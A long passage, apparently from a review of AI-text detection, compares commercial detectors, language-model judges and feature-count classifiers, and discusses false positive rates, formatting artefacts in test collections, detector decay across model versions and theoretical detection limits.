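Desai's co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which gave the project free credits. Another co-author, Jenna Russell, co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4. But the main result, that general-purpose models now match Pangram, runs against the company's interests. Desai and colleagues also cite a September 2026 evaluation by the firm Vals AI with a similar result.

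The test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, among them the passages of Jabarian and Imas. These are the results for wording:

| Detector | English human texts flagged | Fully generated texts caught | Human ideas in AI wording caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 96.7% | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
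| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| ProseLens (open trained detector) | 0.03% | 93.9% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open model) | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |

Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English human texts and Carbon flagged one, a difference too small to show which has the lower false positive rate. A detector with a true false positive rate of p has a (1 − p)^9687 chance of flagging none of these texts, which is still about 5% when p is 0.03%. Pangram's true rate could therefore be as high as three in 10,000.

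These were also the cleanest human texts in the corpus. Desai and colleagues excluded another 2,002, including everything not in English, because they suspected that some involved machine translation. Sol's accuracy on all the human texts was 99.0%, which implies around 117 false flags. Only about ten of those were in the clean English set, so Sol must have flagged roughly one in twenty of the excluded documents. We can't tell from the labels whether many of these flagged documents contain machine translation or Sol is much less reliable on such material.

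The last column of the table mostly concerns editing, and its lower figures are partly due to how the study defined AI-worded text. It counted any human text that had passed through a model, even though the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these documents. The test therefore does not show whether Pangram or the model judges are better at detecting edits.

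The choice of judge made a large difference on a small set of 50 stories in which people had retold a model's plot in their own words. Carbon and Opus 5.5 recognised the wording of all 50 as human, Sol and Pangram each recognised 48, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 35. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, recognised only one, apparently because it could not judge the wording separately from the machine's plot.

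The judges may have seen the public collections in training, but this probably does not explain their success. Their accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories from after their training cutoffs than on the older fiction. The strongest models also agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98% of 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test was released. They flagged 0.5 to 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. No one knows who wrote those articles, so either the models or Pangram could be wrong.

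The models' reasons resemble what earlier studies found by other means. The models treat hedged assertions as a sign of AI wording, openly stated themes and morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. In one of the retold stories, about a lantern and a firefly, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI, because of the stock choices and the closing moral, and the wording to a person, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so models from different companies still write differently enough to tell apart.

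### What experienced readers notice

People can also learn to detect machine-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked readers to judge 300 articles and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five heavy users was wrong about only one article, which was better than most of the automatic detectors in the study. The readers relied a good deal on words they associated with AI, but also noticed how formal, original and clear an article was.

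Voting accounts for part of this success. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Readers who all look for the same favourite words will share some mistakes, so the gain is likely to be smaller in practice. A single teacher cannot benefit from voting and may also lack the experience. Fortune (2025) points out that such expertise is not widespread and that individual judgement can be inconsistent, which is why institutions with many texts to check turn to software.

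### Does an explanation show what decided the verdict?

A user can check whether a quotation in a language model's explanation is in the text and whether the argument about it makes sense. To find out whether the quoted feature decided the verdict, someone has to change it and ask the model again. Desai and colleagues did this for dates. Opus 5.5 argued from a date that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. When it used this argument on documents with human ideas and AI wording, it judged the wording correctly 35% of the time, compared with about 80% for these documents overall.

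A model's explanation may not show whether the dates it cites affected its verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four verdicts on wording or on ideas changed for Opus 5.5, Sol or Carbon. Running the same prompt twice changed as many. These models probably used the dates to justify verdicts they would have given anyway. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the dates did matter, because the same edit changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI.

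Desai and colleagues found that different models mostly cite the same evidence and interpret it the same way, but agree less on which piece was decisive, so agreement between judges does not solve the problem. Writing out the reasons can still improve the verdict. When the prompt asked for observations first, Sol's accuracy on ideas rose by more than ten points for documents with human ideas in AI wording.

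The prompt can also supply the reasons a model gives for its judgment. One prompt in *READER* (2026) lists cues that suggest AI, such as a steady tone, tidy paragraphs and formulaic openings, and asks for a short rationale. If the answer mentions tidy paragraphs, the model may only be repeating the list.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents TELL, a detector that highlights suspicious passages and explains why it flagged them. In one example, letters from other alphabets replace ordinary ones. TELL correctly gives the text an 86% chance of being AI-generated, while Pangram misclassifies it. TELL's explanation is that AI can produce such letters when it copies or converts text, but somebody probably swapped them in afterwards, and could have done the same to a human text just as easily. The highlighted letters are useful evidence of tampering, even though the explanation is poor.

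Unlike other detectors, simple classifiers with counted features let a reader see exactly how much each feature contributed to the score. For example, if participial clauses have a weight of 0.8 in a logistic regression and a text's rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average, they add 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the score. But a high rate doesn't establish whether the writer was a machine or a person who uses many participial clauses.

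### Cost, upkeep and the choice

At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $376 with Pangram 4.1, $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $2.40 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Desai and colleagues. DeepSeek's lower price doesn't justify its extra errors. For 10,000 essays of that length that students wrote themselves, choosing DeepSeek over Sol would save about $250 but add about 200 false flags, at the rates in the table above.

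Model judges have improved without anyone training them for the task. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) gave the right verdict on wording 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) did so 94% of the time. But providers withdraw and replace models, so a user has to record the exact version and prompt, and test again on texts of known origin when either changes. Pangram retrains its detector for its customers, but a new release can change the verdict on an old text. A detector like SV-Detect needs new labelled examples from time to time, although only its directions and small classifier have to change. The formula for counting a feature stays the same as people and models change how often they use it.

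Counts are the sensible choice for studying how writing differs across a large collection, or wherever other people must be able to recompute the result. They take very little computation and it is clear exactly what they measure, but they are too weak to be the only basis for judging one person's essay. Adding them to a neural detector may improve its performance on edited text, as it did in one of the two comparisons by Shan and colleagues.

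A trained detector is suitable for screening many texts in a language and domain where somebody has measured its false positives. Pangram has the best record for this use, but it is expensive. An open detector such as ProseLens can run on the user's own computers, which helps when the material is confidential, but it misses more than half of the texts that combine human ideas with AI wording.

A model judge makes most sense when a person will read its reasons and check its quotations, or when the texts are so unusual that no trained detector exists for them. It has to be one of the strongest models. Using one usually means sending the text to an outside company, and Desai and colleagues found that the same models can often name the person who wrote an unsigned text. An editor who only wants to know whether a machine wrote an anonymous peer review could also learn who the reviewer is.

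## Testing a detector on data that do not give the answer away

A mismatch in topic or length between human and machine texts can spoil a detector's testing as well as its training. Several widely used collections contain mismatches that are much harder to notice but just as easy to exploit.

### A test procedure

Suppose a university wants to know whether a detector works on its biology lab reports. A sound test has five steps:

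1. Collect human reports from before ChatGPT, and have several current models write reports on the same assignments at about the same length. Run both sets through the same software, so that headings, line breaks and quotation marks come out alike.
2. Try to separate the two sets with a simple program that sees only length, punctuation and formatting. If it succeeds, repair the collection before testing any detector.
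3. Keep at least one model and one course out of everything the detector learns from.
4. Choose the threshold on one set of human reports and count the false flags on another.
5. Report the share of machine reports that the detector catches at that threshold, separately for each model and course, next to the false positive rate.

To show whether a detector works on new models, a test must hold back all the texts from at least one model, not just a random sample of texts. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4, but only 3.8% of those by Meta's next model,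 Muse-Glimmer. A random split would have put rewrites by every version into the training data and hidden this failure.

A threshold chosen on one set of human texts may flag a different share of another set, even when the two are similar. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports results for thresholds chosen to flag 1% of human peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Binoculars flagged 0.9% of human reviews from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. GLTR flagged 10.6% of the human reviews in the part of the test with GPT reviews and 1.4% in the part with Llama reviews.

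The test also needs enough human texts to show that a detector rarely flags them by mistake. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models. With 95% confidence, no false flags in 200 human texts shows only that the false positive rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts with no false flags.

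### Line breaks and double spaces

Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied the simple program from step 2 to their ten scientific collections. Six of these are related, because the organisers of two detection competitions, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, built on an earlier collection called M4. In all ten, models wrote the machine-generated texts from a title or prompt, without a human draft.

The program was a logistic regression with 27 surface features. They include the length of the text and its words and sentences, the type-token ratio, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and capitals. Four describe formatting: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. No feature records which words a text contains. Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the formatting, turning line breaks and runs of spaces into single spaces and replacing curly quotes and long dashes with plain characters,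 and repeated the test:

| Collection | Macro F1, original formatting | Macro F1, normalised | AUROC of the four formatting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4 abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| SemEval peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 |
| COLING peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 |
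| IDMGSP paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2 computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| GPABench2 physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 |
| CHEAT computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

On the first three collections, the program beat all the detectors in the main comparison, the best of which reached 0.868, because the human and machine abstracts were formatted differently. The human abstracts came from the preprint server arXiv and kept their original line breaks, with lines typically 76 characters wide, while most of the machine abstracts were one unbroken block. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval collections also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Classifying the SemEval abstracts by double spaces alone is therefore 99% accurate. The COLING version no longer had the double-space difference,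 but 91% of its human abstracts and only 26% of its machine abstracts contained line breaks.

Some detectors cannot use these cues. RoBERTa, one of the neural networks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained, has a tokenizer that preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa's discards them. On the three sets of abstracts, RoBERTa scored 0.995 to 0.997 and DeBERTa 0.69 to 0.77. Someone comparing only these scores would conclude that RoBERTa was a much better detector.

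The advantage disappeared on new material, where RoBERTa trained on the arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on each of the four collections outside the M4 family. A program gets exactly that score by giving every text in a balanced test the same label, because the score averages an F1 of 0.667 for that label and 0 for the other. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the formatting before training, the average on the four collections rose to 0.652, which is still poor. Scores on the original three fell by about 0.225, but these lower scores better reflect how well the detector recognises machine-generated text.

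They also found that M4 contains each human abstract five times, once for each model, so only about 3,000 of its 15,000 human abstracts are distinct. Keeping all copies of a text together in either the training or the test data hardly changed the results.

### Changing only the formatting

Even if the data contain a cue, an existing detector may not use it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran a counterfactual test in which they changed the formatting of machine texts but not the words. Their program wrapped the lines at widths typical of the human texts in the same collection and added double spaces, curly quotes and dashes at the rates found in those texts. It then checked that the letters and digits had not changed.

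When human-style formatting changes a detector's verdict from machine to human, the cause may be the formatting style or a fragile detector's sensitivity to any disturbance. The test therefore includes a placebo, in which the program reformats the same texts to match the typical machine text. Suppose a detector had correctly identified 100 machine texts, but labels 60 of them human after the human-style formatting and 10 after the placebo. The net effect is the difference between 60% and 10%, or 50 percentage points.

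Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three public detectors that had not trained on these collections. The one most affected came from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, human-style formatting reversed a net 42 to 58% of its correct verdicts on machine texts. The detector had caught only 32 to 44% of the machine texts before the change, so the reversals affected a minority of them. Over all the machine abstracts, its average machine score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than under the placebo. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of correct decisions reversed, but its results show that this is the drop in the score.) An older detector for GPT-2 text lost a net 23 to 35% of its correct verdicts. RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing program, lost 5 to 18%, and its average score barely changed.

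The IDMGSP introductions are a good check because there the machine texts are the ones with line breaks. As expected, the effect reversed. Machine-style formatting flipped 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct classifications, while human-style formatting flipped only 7.9%. On CHEAT, where the two classes have similar formatting, there was no reliable effect.

For all three detectors, giving human texts machine-style formatting changed at most 2% of correct verdicts. On this material, therefore, formatting mostly helped machine texts pass as human and seldom caused human texts to be labelled machine-generated.

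### Differences of style that remain

Normalising barely changed the results on GPABench2 and CHEAT. Classifying these abstracts by formatting alone was close to guessing, but a classifier using counts of words and word pairs scored at least 0.99. The main surface cue was average word length, which cleaning cannot equalise without changing the words. Fast-DetectGPT, which had never trained on these abstracts, also separated them well. ChatGPT and the human authors evidently wrote abstracts differently.

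The difference may not extend to other models or prompts. ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts in both resources, and those in GPABench2 came from only four prompt templates. A detector could learn patterns specific to one model and a few prompts, then fail on text from another model.

Formatting differences can also come from the model itself. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built from a language model's internal features. Another model described each feature in plain words so that a person can inspect the cues. One useful cue in a collection of peer reviews was a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. All the classifiers trained on that collection were nearly perfect even at a 1% false positive rate, which the researchers regard as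 a sign that the task is artificially easy.

Some researchers recommend removing every formatting feature. Dugan and colleagues reply that a quirk may belong in a detector if AI text shows it consistently across contexts. The argument depends on where the quirk came from. GPT-4o produced the double colons itself, whereas the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts came from how the human texts were collected. But even a quirk the model produced disappears if a submission form strips the formatting, so a detector that will read plain text should be tested on plain text.

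### Training on one collection and testing on another

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested how well detectors using counted features transfer to other data. They started with 38 features, covering length, vocabulary, grammar, readability and tone, and kept the 30 most useful for each of two collections, PAN and COLING. PAN consists of essays, news and fiction, including some texts whose authors had tried to disguise their style. COLING, the full English set from the 2025 competition, is larger and more varied.

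Four kinds of classifier learned from one collection and then faced both. Two are linear in the researchers' grouping: logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the classes. The other two, random forest and XGBoost, are tree-based. The figures are F1 scores for the machine class, out of 100. The last row is a calculation from the published counts of human and machine texts:

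| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Flagging every text | about 78 | about 77 | about 77 | about 78 |

The classifiers trained on PAN did no better on COLING than a rule that flags every text as machine-generated. Even the best classifier trained and tested on COLING did only slightly better than that rule. In a sample of 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a false positive rate of 74%.

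Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that tree-based models fit the details of their training collection too closely, while linear models generalise better. A tree can learn a narrow rule, such as "one paragraph and fewer than 200 words means machine", which may hold in a single collection by chance. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so it is less able to learn such rules. It transferred better than both tree-based classifiers in both directions. The support vector machine beat them in only one direction and came last in the other, so the advantage of linear models is less consistent than Pudasaini and colleagues imply.

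Part of the drop may also come from a measurement error rather than from differences in style. The most important feature for the XGBoost model trained on PAN was the variety of part-of-speech tags, defined as their entropy. Its average is about 2.3 in PAN and 12 in COLING. With some 50 tags, entropy cannot exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6, so the researchers probably computed the feature differently in the two collections. A tree that had learned a cut-off near 2.3 would then put every COLING text on the same side, which would hurt tree-based models in particular.

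The most important feature in the COLING model was the number of paragraphs. Human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it misclassified as machine-generated had a median of one, the same as the machine texts it detected. A student's essay pasted as a single block would therefore have looked machine-generated.

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the classifiers on text from newer models. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 18% of Gemini's. The test included no human texts, so it did not measure false positives, and a classifier that flags three-quarters of human writing will also miss few machine-generated texts.

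### How 95% accuracy can become 15% detection

Even a fair collection can give a flattering result if the report contains only the accuracy. Take 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts with these invented scores:

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 10 | 150 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 50 | 810 |
| Below 0.5 | 940 | 40 |

The detector has an AUROC of about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 human texts and 960 of 1,000 machine texts, so it is 95% accurate. But it also flags 60 people who wrote their own texts. A false positive rate of 1% allows only ten such flags, so the threshold has to rise to 0.95. At that threshold, the detector catches 150 machine texts, or 15%.

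Another detector with the same 95% accuracy could do far better. If its scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves of the same width, it would catch about 83% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The difference comes from the few human texts with very high scores, which a test with too few human writers can easily miss.

Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors on text from four models, using tasks and data that none of the detectors' developers had used. One detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught less than 20% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Over the whole test, Binoculars caught 58% at that rate and Fast-DetectGPT 49%, although their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.84. Log-rank had an AUROC of 0.78 and caught only 9%.

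In this test, too, the human and machine texts differed in length. In the abstract-writing task, the human texts averaged 2,082 tokens and the machine texts 428, while in summarisation the human texts were shorter. Tufts and colleagues deliberately chose long human texts, which they expected to be easier to recognise as human. The low detection rates are therefore unlikely to be due to an unfairly difficult test, at least in the tasks where the human texts were longer.

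### What RAID showed, and where detectors stand now

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve detectors after adjusting their thresholds in each domain to flag 5% of human texts. In five domains, a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text caught over 95% of GPT-2's output but rarely more than 60% of other models' texts. Detection also depended on how the generating model chose its tokens. Adding a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse a token, lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points.

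The thresholds varied greatly. RADAR needed a threshold of 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews to keep its false positive rate at 5%. It caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews, because so many human reviews scored near 1 that hardly any machine text could score higher. Using the recipe threshold for film reviews would have falsely flagged a large number of human reviews. At a threshold of 0.5, which looks like a natural default, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23% of the human texts in RAID, while GPTZero flagged almost none.

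A public test also becomes less informative as developers adapt their detectors to it. Dugan and colleagues kept the labels for a tenth of RAID secret for this reason, but still expect some adaptation.

Older methods have performed poorly on text from newer models. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT detected only 2% of news texts by GPT-5-Chat while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

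A newly trained detector may still miss machine text from unfamiliar sources. In their 2026 study, Dugan and colleagues trained a neural detector on texts from the COLING competition and set a 5% false positive rate. It caught 98.9% of machine texts from familiar sources but 53.2% in the competition's final test, which included unfamiliar sources. On that test, a simple classifier caught 89.1% using internal features of the detector's underlying language model, taken before any training for detection. A classifier using over 930 features of grammar, punctuation and function words caught 33.6%.

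The best current detectors, such as Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, do much better on average than any of these (see the results in *Frontier models need only one text*). But a detector that does well on average across many collections can still fail in one domain. Pangram 4 labelled only 10.8% of mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra as AI or mixed, according to *SnapJudge* (2026). The paper's own text detector, set to a false positive rate of 0.005%, caught 27% of such proofs, and 65% after retraining with a small amount of text from the newest models.

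## Rechecking the signals when new models appear

A new model can affect detection in three ways. A particular word or construction may stop being a useful sign of machine writing, a detector that nobody updates may miss the new model's text, or human and machine text may become so alike that no detector could separate them. Only the third would make detection impossible, since researchers can replace a marker that no longer works and developers can retrain an outdated detector. People often take evidence for one of these problems as evidence for all three.

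### Markers come and go

"Delve" is the best-known marker to have faded. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Words that earlier research had linked to language models, including "delve", "intricate" and "showcase", rose sharply until 2024 and then declined. The papers' word choice had also become denser and their vocabulary wider, and those changes did not reverse. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) found that "delve" became rarer in model-assisted prose after mid-2024, while "underscore" and "notably" continued to rise.

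Published papers cannot show why a word became less common. Authors may have started deleting it because they knew it suggested machine-generated text, or newer models may produce it less often. To check whether the models changed, a researcher has to give old and new ones the same prompts and compare their unedited output.

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, started with essays on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation that other researchers had collected from six models in 2024. In 2026 they gave the same prompts to six more models. They cut the essays on health misinformation into 10,000-word samples and compared the rates of the 150 most common words. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of word rates on which the samples differed most.

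That combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation and separated the two groups almost exactly, although the analysis did not use dates. All six models from the 2024 collection were on one side, and five of the six from 2026 were on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, came out in mid-2024, so its place among the older models fits the pattern. Words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promoting" were typical of the older group, and "because", "truth", "not" and "but" of the newer one. The style had shifted from formal, noun-heavy prose to more direct argument. Rudnicka and Juzek also reran one of the old models, and its new essays were close to its old ones, so a change in software is unlikely to explain the shift.

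The newer models still differ greatly from each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, or one in every 33 words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. Llama 3.1 70B, from the older group, used 5,500. A lack of contractions was a good sign of GPT-3.5, which used 120 per million, but it would be useless for detecting Haiku 4.5.

### The new habits

New markers have also appeared. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald measured features that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine models at or near the frontier in September 2026, and chats and essays from several small open models. The features included:

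- pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection
- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- reduced object relatives, which leave out "that", as in "the job you hate"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the worksheet hoped to teach"

All nine frontier models used more rare word sequences and more of these inanimate subjects than people did. Most also stacked more nouns and, in chats, used more reduced object relatives. The human baseline for rare word sequences and inanimate subjects was only school essays, 2,934 of them with high marks, on the same assignments the models received. But the models were not asked to write like pupils, and adult professionals might use more unusual word pairs than teenagers. For chats, the human baseline was film and television subtitles, which are a poor match for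 an assistant's replies.

Clark and colleagues therefore made a second baseline by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it where a more ordinary phrasing was available. Rare word pairs, inanimate subjects and reduced relatives all became rarer for almost every frontier model.

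Translation programs tend to use common phrasing, so they would probably remove some rare word pairs from human writing as well. Among the small models, translation had little or no effect on the rare sequences in text by the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3, but it affected text by Olmo 3 Think, the version trained to reason, as much as text by the frontier models. The translation program alone therefore cannot explain the result.

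Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards short answers whether or not they are easy to read. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. Most of the events allowed a longer and a shorter correct version, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". The reward was 1 for a correct sentence, minus a penalty λ for each token. Some runs also included a term β that discouraged the model from moving far from its original behaviour. In theory, training should then change the odds of the short version as follows:

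new odds = old odds × e^(λΔ/β)

Here Δ is the number of tokens saved. With λ = 0.1, β = 0.04 and one token saved, the odds of the short version rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. A model that had used the two versions equally often would then choose the short one about 92% of the time. When β was zero, even the smallest penalty made the model drop "that" in over 98% of the trained constructions where it was optional. The change also spread to similar constructions outside the training, such as "so (that)". Of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted, and only when β was zero.

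The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone intending it. It did not test whether such a penalty causes the stacked nouns or the inanimate subjects, and nobody outside the companies knows how strongly they penalise frontier models for length.

These habits can weaken quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across chats, coding and essays, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. A detector built around these features of Opus 5 would have had a weaker signal in the next version. Opus 5.5 may still be easy to recognise by other features.

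### What happens to a detector that nobody updates

The experiment by Nakajima and Mizuno, in which 23 model versions rewrote scientific abstracts, shows that a detector's accuracy tends to drop suddenly. For 20 of the versions, they could train a detector on the same company's earlier models alone. It caught at least 85% of the new version's rewrites in 18 cases. The exceptions were Muse-Glimmer, where it caught hardly any, and GPT-5, where it caught 26.6%. Detectors trained on a single version show how uneven the transfer is:

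| Trained on rewrites by | Tested on rewrites by | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version | at most 0.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol or Terra | GPT-4 | at most 0.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% |

A detector trained on one company's model may work well on another company's model from the same period but fail on a later model from the first company. It can also fail on earlier models, so replacing all the old training texts with new ones can make it miss older machine text still in circulation.

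Nakajima and Mizuno compared these results with the differences in vocabulary between versions. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of word frequencies, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all words. The divergence is 0 when the two versions have identical word frequencies and 1 when they have no words in common. If one version uses two words equally often and the other uses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15.

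Across all 253 pairs of versions, the more the two vocabularies differed, the less well detection transferred between them, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also had the two vocabularies furthest from that of any predecessor from the same company. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using this divergence as an early warning. But calculating it requires sample texts from the new model, and anyone who has those can run the detector on them directly. Samples need not cost much. Clark and colleagues paid about $11 for 630 essays from nine frontier models.

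Retraining on everything also has a drawback. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran all 23 single-version detectors side by side and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged about 1%. They then trained one detector on a mixture of rewrites by all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, even though its training data included some of them. Finally, they kept the 23 detectors but set their thresholds jointly to bring false flags down to the single detector's level. This still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

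Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector, had the same weakness. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as fully human, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. Its miss rate had no significant relationship with the models' release dates. A model's age is also a poor guide to how well counted features will detect its text, since a single model, GPT-OSS 120B, accounted for the worst result in Shan and colleagues' tests. Pangram has since withdrawn version 3.3.2, and the result does not show how well its current version would do. The rewrites were also a hard test because each model reduced a human abstract to its main points and then wrote it out again, which kept the human content.

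Older detectors can show similar swings within a single model family. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports results on EvoBench, a benchmark of successive model versions. Across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AUROC of a RoBERTa detector varied by up to 0.55, while RADAR's varied by only 0.03. RADAR was steady but not especially accurate, with an average AUROC of just 0.73.

### Newer writers and newer judges

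If machine text were becoming indistinguishable from human text, the newest judges should be struggling with it as well. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested this with 15 general-purpose models from three generations. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from the same prompts, in plain prose without headings or lists. Each then judged all 15,000 machine texts and 1,000 human ones, with no examples to learn from. The table gives the average error rates for each generation of judges:

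| Judges | Missed texts by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed texts by 2024–25 models | Missed texts by 2026 models | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 (2 models) | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 (5 models) | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 (8 models) | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The 2026 judges missed the newest texts about twice as often as older ones. But judges improved by much more than that between the last two generations. The share of the newest texts they missed fell from 48.1% to 13.4%, and the share of human texts they flagged as machine-generated fell to a tenth of its previous level.

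The extra difficulty mostly affected the weaker judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score was 93% for texts by GPT-3.5 but 68% for texts by Kimi K2.6, while GPT-5.5 scored between 98.3% and 99.0% on texts by each of the 15 models. Models did not generally recognise their own writing better than that of others. Four did significantly better on their own texts than on texts by other models of their generation, and three did significantly worse.

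The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The human texts came from M4GT-Bench, which has been public since 2024, so the 2026 judges may have seen some of them in training. The judges may also have noticed that the human texts were laid out differently from the uniform machine prose. Neither possibility would explain why the same judges missed more of the newest texts, so that finding looks sound.

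### The limit on any possible detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

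A detector's flagged texts form such a set. The true positive rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Taking the area under this upper limit for every false positive rate gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

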